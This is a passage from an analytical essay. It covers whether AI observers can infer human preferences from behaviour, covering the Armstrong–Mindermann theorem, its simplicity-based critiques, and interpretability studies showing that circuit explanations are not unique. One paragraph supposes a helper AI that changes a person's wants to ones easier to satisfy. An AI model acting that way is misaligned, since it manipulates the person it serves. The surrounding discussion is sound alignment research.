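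They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object's description. Under the corresponding prior, each extra bit of length halves the probability of a planner-reward pair. The length depends on the programming language, and we could invent a language in which any pair we choose has the program "0" and every other pair needs a very long one. An object's complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like if we pick the languages, and researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

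Armstrong and Mindermann therefore defined a standard of their own. They listed six basic operations that they thought any sensible language should be able to express briefly:

1. Attach the empty reward function to a planner.
2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward function.
3. Run a planner on its reward function to get the policy.
4. Reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function.
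5. Turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it.
6. Turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it and 0 for anything else.

The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop that runs through the available actions and remembers the best one so far.

We can chain these operations to turn any compatible pair into any of three degenerate pairs. We first apply operation 3 to get the policy. From the policy, operations 5 and 1 give the indifferent planner with the empty reward function. Operations 6 and 2 instead give the greedy planner with a reward function that rewards whatever the agent does, and operation 4 turns this pair into its negative, which describes an agent that always does what it likes least. The paper's fourth transformation applies operation 4 alone to the original pair.

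A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these four transformations ever adds more than *c* bits to the length of the shortest program for a pair. By Proposition 7, the shortest program for each of the three degenerate pairs in such a language is at most *c* bits longer than that for the simplest pair compatible with the policy. The proof transforms the simplest compatible pair into a degenerate one, which by definition adds at most *c* bits. If the simplest pair needs a million bits and *c* is 200, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200.

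In Armstrong's informal version, the indifferent planner contains all the information about the agent, while with the greedy planner the reward function contains it all. The total complexity is nearly the same in both cases, because any pair of planner and reward function must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these degenerate pairs contain hardly anything else.

Proposition 8 is about the pair that people would consider correct. Reversing both signs adds at most *c* bits. Reversing them again restores the original pair, also for at most *c* bits, so the two complexities differ by at most *c*. This holds for every compatible pair, however complicated. Even if the observer found the right account of Mara by favoring simplicity, the account on which she wants exactly the opposite would be nearly as simple.

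"Close by" means within *c* bits, so the pairs need not be equally probable. A pair 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable under the matching prior. One of the paper's reviewers made a related complaint that an earlier draft had not bounded a constant, and thought the theorem would show little if that constant were large. The published version leaves readers to choose a *c* that seems small enough.

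The example of Mara can't illustrate any of this, because all five accounts of her are so short that their lengths differ by less than any plausible *c*. The propositions are informative only for something as complicated as a whole person.

### Charging for running time

One objection is that the greedy pair, though short, wastes computation. To choose an action, the greedy planner computes the reward of every available action, and each of these computations runs the policy. With ten actions, the policy runs ten times for one decision. A measure of complexity that also counted running time might therefore penalize the greedy pair.

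Armstrong and Mindermann considered two such measures, one that adds the running time to the length of the program and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. Neither affects the indifferent planner, which does not use its reward function and takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

For the greedy pair, the paper changes the set-up slightly, so that the planner receives the program that computes the scores instead of the scores. A modified greedy planner first checks whether this program has the form "run the policy, then give 1 if it chose this action and 0 otherwise". If so, it takes out the policy and runs it once. If not, it behaves like the ordinary greedy planner. The modified planner always gives the same answer as the ordinary one, and takes only a little more computation than running the policy. According to Proposition 10, with this change the degenerate pairs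 are still among the simplest on both measures. The paper only sketches the proof.

Other people had suggested limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. This fails because the empty reward function is as simple as possible, and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Another suggestion was to require that the planner and the reward function be about equally complex. This excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but we can build others by dividing the situations into two groups and using the indifferent planner in one and the greedy planner in the other.

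Mara's case is an example of such a mixture. On rested evenings, exercise scores 1 and she chooses the option with the highest score. On tired evenings, every option scores 0 and her planner picks television. This is reading A without the claim that she wants to exercise when she is tired. That claim doesn't affect her behavior, because the planner ignores the scores on those evenings.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that simplicity "of any form" does not seem sufficient to infer preferences from behavior, but this goes beyond what they proved. Rohin Shah found the proof suggestive but noted that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every way machine learning researchers favor simple models.

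### Is the reading people would endorse more complicated?

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but leaves open whether the pair that people would endorse is just as close. If it were, the observer would have a short list of candidates that included the right one. In Conjecture 9, Armstrong and Mindermann proposed that a "reasonable" pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, is not close to the minimum complexity. They couldn't prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and anyone who had one could search for the pair that satisfied it. They gave three arguments for it instead.

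The first is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of this irrationality would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People judge one another's lapses easily, but that ability may still be hard to program, since recognizing faces is also easy for us and took programmers decades to reproduce.

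This argument establishes less than it may seem to. Any effect of the social security numbers on people's bids is already part of their policy, so the degenerate pairs have to describe it too. Since the policy can be worked out from the reasonable pair, the complexity of that pair is roughly the complexity of the policy plus the number of bits needed to specify the pair once the policy is known. Conjecture 9 requires that number of bits to be large compared with *c*.

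The second argument concerns that number. People disagree about what is rational, even when they agree about what someone did. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of a famous puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of questions in a survey can change the values people report. A particular division of a policy into wants and mistakes would therefore also contain information about whoever made it, including their culture and what they had recently heard.

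I find this the best of the three arguments, and the chocolate auction gives a rough idea of how much information is needed. For each influence on a bid, someone has to decide whether it is a bias or a pleasure. If psychologists know of several hundred biases and each needs a separate yes or no, the decisions take several hundred bits. But a short general rule might settle them all at once, for instance that an influence is a bias if the person would want to be rid of it. People's disagreement shows that they don't all apply the same rule, but a short rule could still give the right answers. The argument depends largely on whether such a rule exists.

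The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behavior and have not found one. Revealed preference is the most explicit attempt, and behavioral economists have criticized it heavily. Armstrong and Mindermann call this failure indicative but not a proof, and even that may overstate the evidence. People failed for about two thousand years to find the laws of motion, which turned out to be simple.

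In an earlier version of the paper, the assumption behind the conjecture was a premise of a theorem. The reviewer who complained about the constant called this premise strong and unjustified, then raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation. The published paper still opens its discussion of simplicity with an "informal theorem" in which the degenerate pairs are less complex than the reasonable one. The authors proved only part of this, that no pair is simpler than the degenerate ones by more than *c* bits. The rest depends on Conjecture 9, and some readers have rejected the argument from simplicity altogether.

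### Planner and reward, belief and meaning

An observer can explain the same behavior with different combinations of planner and reward, just as Davidson's interpreter can explain the same utterance with different combinations of belief and meaning. The woman who calls a whale a fish may have a false belief or may be using a word in an unusual way, and Mara may have a faulty planner or an unusual preference. Ng and Russell limit the possible explanations by assuming a perfect planner, and Davidson's principle of charity does the same for interpretations of speech.

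But the parallel is imperfect in several ways. Quine had no second manual for a whole language to show his critics, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann can write a rival account of any agent in one line, because they place no limits on what a planner may be. Davidson's interpreter is limited by a theory of the individual words and by the need to make the speaker intelligible. An account on which Mara wants nothing, or always does what she likes least, would not count as an interpretation by his standards. The accounts that meet those standards may be much more alike, which is partly why Davidson could compare them to temperature scales. That comparison would not fit accounts that imply opposite advice for Mara.

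According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson, unlike Quine, thought that the facts about meaning are real and that rival interpretations describe the same facts in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann, by contrast, write as if each person has a true planner and a true reward function, which an observer of her behavior can't identify. Their theorem doesn't depend on this assumption and would also hold for an agent that had no wants. An observer couldn't tell from the agent's behavior that it had none, either.

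## Does a preference for simple explanations really fail?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest accounts of a person's policy, but they only conjectured that the reasonable pair is more complicated. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thought their arguments for the conjecture did not rule out an obvious alternative, which he called the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*. It holds that the "intended" pair, the one people would endorse, is the shortest way to generate the policy.

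Suppose we had the shortest program that reproduces everything Mara would ever do. If the hypothesis is true, one part of this program stores what she wants and the other works out what she does about it, lapses included. To write down the indifferent planner, we need a program for her policy, and this is the shortest one. The degenerate pair is then the intended pair plus a little extra code that hides the division into wants and planning, so a search through programs in order of length would find the intended pair first.

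This is compatible with Proposition 7, which leaves open which pair is the simplest. Kokotajlo didn't believe the hypothesis, but he complained that the paper had given hardly any evidence against it.

### Does the right account have to list her mistakes?

Armstrong answered that the intended pair contains information about people's biases that the degenerate pairs lack. Given a planner and a reward function, we can calculate how far a person falls short of what she wants in each situation. For each degenerate pair, the shortfall is the same in every situation, just as Mara never fails under reading B and always fails under its negative. For the intended pair, it varies in a complicated pattern, because people's biases do.

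Armstrong compared the pairs to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture, which stands for the policy. Another unpacks into the same picture and a second, detailed one, which stands for the pattern of mistakes. If we have compressed both files as far as possible, the file with two pictures must be larger, unless we could have worked out the second picture from the first. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, he wrote more briefly that human biases and preferences together contain more information than human behavior does.

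Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question. If his hypothesis is true, the smallest file for the policy already contains the pattern of mistakes, so including the second picture adds almost nothing to its size. He also denied that containing more information makes something more complex. The phrase "twenty nines" is shorter than 99999999999999999999, although it also contains the spelling of "nine". Every program that generates a policy has details that the policy doesn't determine, yet the policy's complexity is, by definition, the length of the shortest such program.

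Armstrong granted that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the mistakes, but he counted people's failure to find one as evidence against it. That evidence is weak. If the hypothesis is true, there is a very short method, which is to find the shortest program that generates the policy and then read off its two parts. The search would take far too long for anyone to carry out, so it means little that nobody has. The method does require the shortest program to have two recognizable parts, and whether people are like that is an open empirical question.

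### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo also objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, much as an interpreter explains behavior with a planner and a reward function. Degenerate pairs exist in physics too. One pair combines an empty initial state with a single law that every event in the actual history happens. Another puts the whole history into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Each is only slightly longer than the true pair, because we can use the true pair to generate the history. If this were enough to defeat simplicity, we couldn't use simplicity to find the laws of physics either.

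Armstrong thought the cases were very different. Physicists want to predict what happens, which corresponds to learning a person's policy. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power would be finished, whereas an interpreter who knew the whole policy would still have to divide it up. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and for that they need to separate laws from initial conditions. Suppose we ask whether anyone would have launched a nuclear weapon if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. In the theory of the void, the one enormous law produces the actual history whatever the initial conditions, so the theory implies that publishing the codes would have been safe.

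Kokotajlo seems right that the division matters in both subjects, but physicists can check theirs. The same laws apply to countless situations, so physicists can test them under new conditions, for example by dropping a ball from a new height. As one reader of the exchange pointed out, an interpreter sees a person's planner applied to only one reward function, and never sees the reward function. To test a claim about Mara's planner in the same way, we would have to change her wants, leave her planner alone and watch what she did.

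In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong makes a related comparison with a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. We can test the hypothesis that gravity will reverse next Tuesday by waiting, but the angel theory will always fit the evidence as well as Einstein's, so evidence will never change the odds we first gave the two. That is harmless in physics, since we can use either theory to calculate an orbit. Evidence also can't change the odds between two accounts of Mara that make the same predictions about her evenings, but those accounts may lead her flatmate to give opposite advice.

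A commenter noticed an exception. Someone who cared about the welfare of angels would behave differently depending on which theory she believed, even though no observation could distinguish the theories. The flatmate is in the same position because he cares about what Mara wants, and the equivalent accounts differ on that.

### What are a few bits worth?

A simplicity prior halves the probability of a pair for every extra bit, so even differences of less than *c* bits matter. Suppose the shortest program for Mara's whole policy takes about a million bits, and consider only five pairs in two cases. In the first case, Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. In the second, it takes 20 more bits to say which parts of her behavior are mistakes.

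| Pair | Extra bits if the hypothesis is true | Probability | Extra bits if it is false | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended pair | 0 | 91.3% | 20 | 1 in 2 million |
| Negative of the intended pair | 4 | 5.7% | 24 | 1 in 35 million |
| Indifferent planner, empty rewards | 6 | 1.4% | 0 | 48.5% |
| Greedy planner, rewards for whatever she does | 6 | 1.4% | 0 | 48.5% |
| Negative of the greedy pair | 10 | 0.1% | 4 | 3.0% |

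For example, if the hypothesis is true, the negative of the intended pair is 4 bits longer and so has 1/16 of its weight. The five weights are 1, 1/16, 1/64, 1/64 and 1/1024, which add up to about 1.095, so the intended pair has 1/1.095, or 91.3%, of the total weight.

Both cases satisfy Propositions 7 and 8 with *c* = 10, so the propositions don't determine whether a preference for simplicity makes the intended pair more than 90% probable or puts the odds against it at two million to one. Showing that the rivals are almost as simple is therefore not enough for Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, which depends on their conjecture that the intended pair is longer than its rivals. A difference of just 20 bits would be enough.

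The sign flip looks like a stronger argument because it applies to every pair, including those left after we exclude the degenerate ones. In *bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, Armstrong calls it the most compact illustration of the problem. Kokotajlo replied that if simplicity couldn't separate a pair from its negative, it couldn't separate any theory from a pointlessly inverted version of itself, and we would have to give up on simplicity everywhere.

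The few bits of difference in length matter here too. Suppose the flatmate gives probability *w* to a reward function *R* and a smaller probability *v* to its negative. An option that scores *x* under *R* scores −*x* under the negative, so its expected score is *wx* − *vx* = (*w* − *v*)*x*. Since *w* − *v* is positive, his options keep the order they have under *R*. If the intended pair is just one bit shorter, the probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓, every expected score is a third of what it was, and his advice is the same as if he were certain of *R*.

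But there are far more than five pairs. A thousand rivals, each ten bits longer than the intended pair, would together be about as probable as it is. Armstrong thinks such rivals are easy to find. He told Kokotajlo that two bits of information would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but that others nearly as bad would replace them. His example is an almost perfectly rational person whose one bias is to name prices far from any number he has just heard. People do the opposite, but this account, with whatever rewards make it fit their behavior, is probably simpler than the true one, which has to cover every human bias.

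Even an unlikely reading can be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a helper that can change people as well as advise them. It might make Mara pursue wants that are very easy to satisfy instead of her own. If she lost little by the standard of her original wants, even a tiny probability that the new wants are the ones that count could make the change look worthwhile.

### Simple in which language?

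The table assumes that the intended pair is four bits shorter than its negative, but nothing about Mara guarantees this. If a programming language has a short command for finding the highest number in a list, and finding the lowest takes an extra step, then a planner that picks the highest score is shorter than one that picks the lowest. Another language might have the short command for the lowest number instead, which might suit engineers who think of a control system as minimizing a cost function. In that language the lengths swap, so odds of 16 to 1 in favor of what Mara wants become odds of 16 to 1 in favor of the opposite, and the flatmate's advice reverses too.

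Scientists also have to choose a language when they measure simplicity, but the choice seldom causes trouble. A theory that predicts badly loses probability with every observation, so enough data will erase any advantage the language gave it. Accounts that fit Mara's whole policy all make the same predictions about her, so any advantage the language gives one of them is permanent. A particular language might still give the right answer, but whoever chose the language would have supplied that answer, just as if they had made a normative assumption.

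Another objection is that we may have no good reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for that belief, and criticizes the fact that people who discuss Occam's razor rarely ask whether following it leads to good decisions. It quotes a 2025 defense by Sterkenburg, who argues from statistical learning theory and doesn't assume that the truth is simple. But such arguments concern learning to predict from limited data, and an observer who already knows Mara's whole policy has nothing left to predict.

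### Taking people at their word

Another reader of the exchange thought that the theorem leaves out the best evidence, which is what people say about themselves. People call some of their own acts mistakes, for example by admitting that a more rational person would have left the television and gone to exercise, and they would deny that they want nothing. If we require an account of someone's wants and mistakes to agree with these remarks, we seem to exclude the degenerate pairs. Physicists have no comparable evidence about where the laws of nature end and initial conditions begin. The reader accepted that the theorem might apply to a mind picked at random from all possible minds, but we know much more than that about human beings. We would know more even about aliens from our own universe, since we could ask how they had evolved.

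Armstrong replied that a claim is a speech act, and that we still have to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. He is right as far as the theorem goes, because Mara's policy already includes everything she would ever say, so all five accounts of her predict "I wish I had gone running" equally well. On the empty reading, she wants nothing even though she constantly talks about what she wants. This sounds absurd only because we assume that people who sincerely say they want something usually do. Davidson's interpreter gets that assumption from the principle of charity, but the observer in the theorem doesn't have it.

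The assumption that people describe their own biases accurately is short, so it would be easy to add, and it excludes many strange accounts of their preferences. But it isn't quite true. People have what Armstrong and Mindermann call a partial "blind spot" for their own biases, so we would also need to know when to disbelieve them.

Kokotajlo gives a good example of a case in which something like Occam's razor does reveal a preference. He imagines someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously to things that don't work. We could take this person at their word and find a separate excuse for each of these facts, or we could explain all three by supposing that they want other people to believe they care. Many of us would prefer the simpler story and conclude that they don't much care about the poor. However, both stories are about a fairly sensible person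 who wants the sort of thing that people often want. Before comparing them, we had already ruled out accounts on which this person wants nothing or always does what they like least.

### Penalizing complicated goals

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy argues, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that behavior alone can reveal an agent's goals. Her proposal doesn't add the length of the planner to the length of the reward function. It compares the length of a goal with the length of the behavior that the goal explains. Leaving aside the agent's beliefs, which the full version also infers, we take a candidate goal *U*, find the shortest policy that achieves *U* at least as well as the agent does, and calculate

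score of *U* = length of that policy − length of *U*.

The best candidates are the goals with the highest scores.

Suppose the goal of winning at chess takes 1,000 bits to state, and a policy that wins as often as a particular strong player takes a million bits to write. The goal of winning then scores 999,000, the difference between the two. The contrived goal of making exactly the moves she makes scores about 0, because it has to include all her moves and so takes about a million bits to state. The goal of losing scores no higher, because a very short policy, such as always resigning on the first move, would lose more often than she does.

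This is an elegant way to exclude the degenerate pairs, but it has problems. A program that searches every possible line of play is short, and with unlimited time it would play perfectly, so the chess player's goal would score very little if only length counted. Kosoy accepts this criticism and thinks a realistic version must count computation too. She conjectured that an ideal agent's policy determines its goals, apart from unimportant differences. The conjecture is false as stated, though another version might be true. The method's usefulness is also in doubt. Kosoy expects that we can infer a goal more or less perfectly only from an agent that already pursues it perfectly, and such an agent needs no help. With a less capable agent, our errors about the goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skillfully.

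Kosoy's proposal also assumes that agents are good at getting what they want, because a goal scores well only if the agent achieves it better than short policies can. This seems reasonable for a chess player, but it is a form of charity, and it is what Armstrong and Mindermann mean by a normative assumption. Kosoy has shown how a small amount of charity, combined with simplicity, might greatly narrow down an agent's possible preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann deny a different claim, that simplicity alone is enough to identify them.

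### Where the dispute stands

Nobody has proved either Kokotajlo's hypothesis or the conjecture that contradicts it. In a talk in July 2020, Armstrong repeated that simplicity is not enough and that a learner needs at least some supervision, such as human-labeled examples. The AI researcher Daniel Filan asked him whether the result depends on a notion of preference so thin that anything in someone's head that affects her decisions could count as one. Armstrong agreed that we need a richer notion, and said that each thing we learn about the structure of preferences rules out more wrong accounts.

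Researchers who build methods for inferring preferences have mostly continued to assume a planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer watching an agent that is still learning to get what it wants. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average regret eventually goes to zero, he can in general learn its favorite action in each state but nothing more about its preferences. To estimate the whole reward function, he needs a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality, which the paper acknowledges does not describe human limitations well.

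Kokotajlo doubts his own hypothesis because he expects that the shortest program that generates a person's behavior won't divide into a planner and a reward function, a worry that has little to do with degenerate pairs. He thinks the program will have many parts, and that people will have to argue about which of them a helper should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. Another participant said he would be astonished if humans had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximize. If they are right, we might find the simplest program and the flatmate might still not know what to do with the remote control.

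## Would looking inside the agent settle the matter?

The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem knows everything Mara would do but nothing about how her brain makes her do it. Someone with exactly the same policy might work quite differently inside, and the theorem leaves open whether that difference would determine what each of them wants. Quine and Lewis asked more broadly whether all the physical facts about a person, including those inside the head, determine what she means, believes and wants. If they do, the theorem shows only that behavior alone doesn't determine what she wants.

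### Why did Alice call?

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which looking inside does seem to help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. The five shared cards are the seven of hearts, the queen of clubs, the king of diamonds and two tens. Alice holds two more kings, giving her three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is just one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold, which means giving up the pot.

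She may want Bob's money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win.

| | Alice thinks she has the better hand | Alice thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| She wants to lose to Bob | Folds | Calls |

In Armstrong's *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Alice's call constrains the combination of her belief and her desire, but neither one alone.

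Now suppose Alice is a program and we can read it. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if the chance is *below* one half. Both call in this hand, but the first seems to be trying to win money and the second to lose it to Bob.

If Alice is human, we could find out whether she wants money or Bob's affection without looking inside her head, by watching what she does after glimpsing Bob's cards or hearing what she tells her friends. Armstrong replied in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that such tests, like the chocolate auction, rely on what we already assume about people. An agent that wants Bob's affection could behave exactly like a money-lover in every situation, leaving only its inner workings to examine.

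### Code without labels

The two programs are easy to understand because their variables have names like "P_win". The parts of a brain have no such labels, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the method works only if the variables mean what they seem to mean.

Without its labels, the card-reading program is a procedure that turns seven cards into a number and calls if the number is above one half. The number is higher when Alice's cards are better. We read it as her estimated chance of winning, but we could also read it as her estimated chance of losing. On that reading, she has the rules of poker backwards and calls because she wants to lose. This is the same sign reversal that gave us the negative of each planner-reward pair, applied to the labels on a single program.

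Most of us will think the reversed labels are silly, and Armstrong tried to say why in *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*. He considered a program with a component that turns Bob's manner into a number. Suppose the program leads Alice to fold when Bob seems confident. She may take his confidence as a sign of a strong hand and fold to save her money, or she may think he is bluffing with a weak hand and fold in order to lose. But suppose the component also learns, and whenever Bob has to show his cards, it adjusts its number in the direction that would make it a better estimate of Alice's chance of winning. Then we have a reason to call the number an estimate of that chance.

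A component's surroundings are sometimes better evidence of an agent's goals than the component itself. Armstrong imagines Alice and Bob as partners in a word game. Bob says "aquatic" to point her to "dolphin", but her map of his word associations leads her to pick "New York", and every correction makes the map worse. By itself, the map could equally well be an accurate one with its sign reversed, used by someone trying to lose. But if the map is part of a larger model of Bob that Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, it makes more sense to conclude that she is trying to understand him and failing.

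Armstrong's reasoning is close to *functionalism*, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, meaning what produces it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads to. If good cards raise a number, revealed hands correct it, and a high value leads to betting, a functionalist will call the number an estimate of the chance of winning, whatever it is made of.

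This improves on behavior alone, but it relies on an assumption. The reversed labels don't contradict anything in the program. They seem wrong because good cards shouldn't cause a belief that one will lose. That seems obviously right, but it is a small piece of charity, since it assumes that beliefs mostly respond to what would make them true.

The same thing happens if we look inside Quine's foreign speaker. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* and later posts, Armstrong proposed testing how well an internal variable tracks something in the world. Such a test could show that whatever becomes active when the speaker says "gavagai" tracks rabbits rather than, say, coming storms. But like pointing, it can't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. Armstrong suggested checking whether the speaker's variables for "part" and "undetached" become active at the same time. That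 would be good evidence if we knew which variables those were, but a translator who favors rabbit parts can reinterpret the variables as well as the words.

### Where Mara's want ends

In a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that it wouldn't unless we also had a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong largely agreed. He distinguished between knowing what an agent does, knowing the algorithm that produces this behavior, and knowing which parts of the algorithm are its beliefs and preferences. A perfect brain model would give us the algorithm, but we could still label its parts as beliefs and preferences in more than one way.

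Suppose a scan of Mara's brain revealed a simple mechanism. Every evening it computes 8 for exercise and 5 for television. When she is tired, a fatigue signal subtracts 6 from exercise, leaving 2. She does whichever has the higher number. Even if we knew this mechanism completely, we could still describe her evenings in two ways. On reading A, she wants exercise to degree 8, and the fatigue signal interferes. On reading B, the fatigue signal is part of how she arrives at what she wants, so on tired evenings she wants exercise only to degree 2.

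If we could operate on her, we could run a test that observation doesn't allow. If we changed only the 8, to a 3, she would stop exercising on rested evenings. That would refute the claim that her choices ignore this number, as the indifferent planner ignores rewards. But if we instead changed the 6 to a 1, she would start exercising on tired evenings. Her choices respond to both numbers, so we still couldn't tell whether the fatigue signal is part of what she wants or an obstacle to it.

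A functionalist would look at what else the numbers cause. If the 8 also leads her to sign up for classes and to feel disappointed the morning after an evening of television, it functions like a desire, and reading A looks right. If the 2 has these effects instead, reading B does. The case is harder if the 8 governs her plans and the 2 governs how much she enjoys the evening, because each number then has part of the causal role of a desire. Her flatmate would have to decide whether her plans or her enjoyment should count for more, and no further fact about the mechanism would settle that for him.

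The problem is likely to be worse in real brains. Armstrong points out that the brain reuses its parts, and that moral feelings about purity, for example, draw on disgust. Biases and preferences may also share much of their machinery, in which case there may be no clear boundary between them.

He still thinks that looking inside is the way to escape the theorem, because two algorithms with the same policy can differ in their preferences. He proposes looking for people's mental models of situations and the labels "better" and "worse" that they attach to what happens in them. He says this requires the normative assumption that these labels correspond to what the person really prefers. A commenter replied that it also requires assumptions about which models and labels are the person's own. For example, Mara's brain presumably contains a model of her flatmate in which he thinks it would be better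 if she went running, so the label "better" is in her head but represents his opinion.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Nobody can yet read a human brain this way. Artificial neural networks are much easier to study, because researchers can record the activation of every neuron, change any of them and run the network again. *Mechanistic interpretability* uses these methods to work out which algorithm a network runs and which parts carry out the steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether more than one explanation of a network can meet the field's own standards for a good explanation.

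They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true (OR) and that the inputs aren't both true (AND), or it could separately detect "first but not second" and "second but not first".

One common approach is to look first for a *circuit*, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is deleted. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent ways to do this per circuit.

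A simplified case shows how one circuit can have several readings. Suppose two neurons both have activation 0 when neither input is true, ½ when one is, and 1 when both are. We can read the upper neuron as OR, by counting ½ as true, and the lower one as AND, by counting ½ as false. We can also swap the two readings. Both ways correctly describe the output as "OR but not AND".

We can test these two readings by running the network with the upper neuron forced to ½ and the lower one to 1, a combination that never arises by itself. If the upper neuron is OR and the lower one is AND, both are now true and the output should be false. If the upper neuron is AND and the lower one is OR, only OR is true and the output should be true.

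Researchers who start from a candidate algorithm use interventions of this kind. They look for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, replace those neurons' activations with ones from a different input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their network, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways of matching neurons to steps.

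Larger networks had more explanations. When the layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation under the approach that starts from algorithms, and none did under the one that starts from circuits. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, but this effect leveled off after four tasks. In a much larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

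These counts probably overstate the problem. A circuit that could do the job if we deleted everything else may not be the part that does it in the intact network, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for what it leaves out. They also counted two explanations as incompatible if these placed the same algorithm in different neurons, but someone who wanted to know whether Alice is after money or after Bob wouldn't care where the answer is stored. The more serious finding is that two different algorithms both passed the intervention test. In one respect the counts are too low. To avoid trivial overcounting, Méloux and colleagues ignored readings that differ only by swapping true and false, but that swap is what turned Alice's chance of winning into her chance of losing.

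Preferring simpler explanations didn't help much here either, since several circuits can be equally small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other. No preference that treats mirror images alike can choose between them.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a deeper problem. To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps, and they usually allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any map is allowed, then under fairly weak conditions every network matches every algorithm perfectly. They also tested untrained language models, with random weights, on completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name.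 The models couldn't do it, but with a flexible enough map they matched an algorithm for doing it 100% of the time. The map itself was supplying the algorithm, just as the indifferent planner supplies all of the behavior.

Allowing only linear maps removes this problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Unlike the assumptions Mara's flatmate needs, this one has nothing to do with what is rational or worth wanting, and researchers can look for evidence about it. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as a language model was trained. This is encouraging because it suggests that the simplicity of the map reflects something the network has learned.

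### What can survive without a unique description?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that we shouldn't expect a network to have one true decomposition, and should judge decompositions by how well they help us understand, predict and intervene. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but less useful to the flatmate, because A and B let him predict and influence Mara equally well but differ on which way he should influence her.

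Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that explanations aren't unique and ask only whether two networks work in the same way. They hand-coded six networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four sorted the list and two counted. They made 100 variants of each network and compared the variants' internal activity without using any description of the algorithms. On a scale where 1 means two groups are indistinguishable, the different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, and sorting scored 0.01 against counting.

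If a test like this showed that Mara's brain works the same way on tired evenings as on evenings when she has a fever, we would have a good reason to favor B, because hardly anyone counts fever evenings as lapses. We would still have to make the judgment about fever ourselves, but only once, and in an easy case. However, Sun and Toneva make their variants by altering the parts of a network that lie outside the relevant circuit, so they have to settle on a circuit first.

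Less is known about large networks, where nobody can list every explanation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied three small pretrained language models using two-step questions. One question, whose answer is "Scar", requires the model first to identify the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, the model often answered "Simba" instead. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

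We can't conclude that a group of neurons is the only place where a model does something just because interfering with it changes the answer, since interfering with another group might have the same effect. This redundancy is a milder problem than indeterminacy because we can still know what each group does, just as we can know what two switches do when both work the same lamp.

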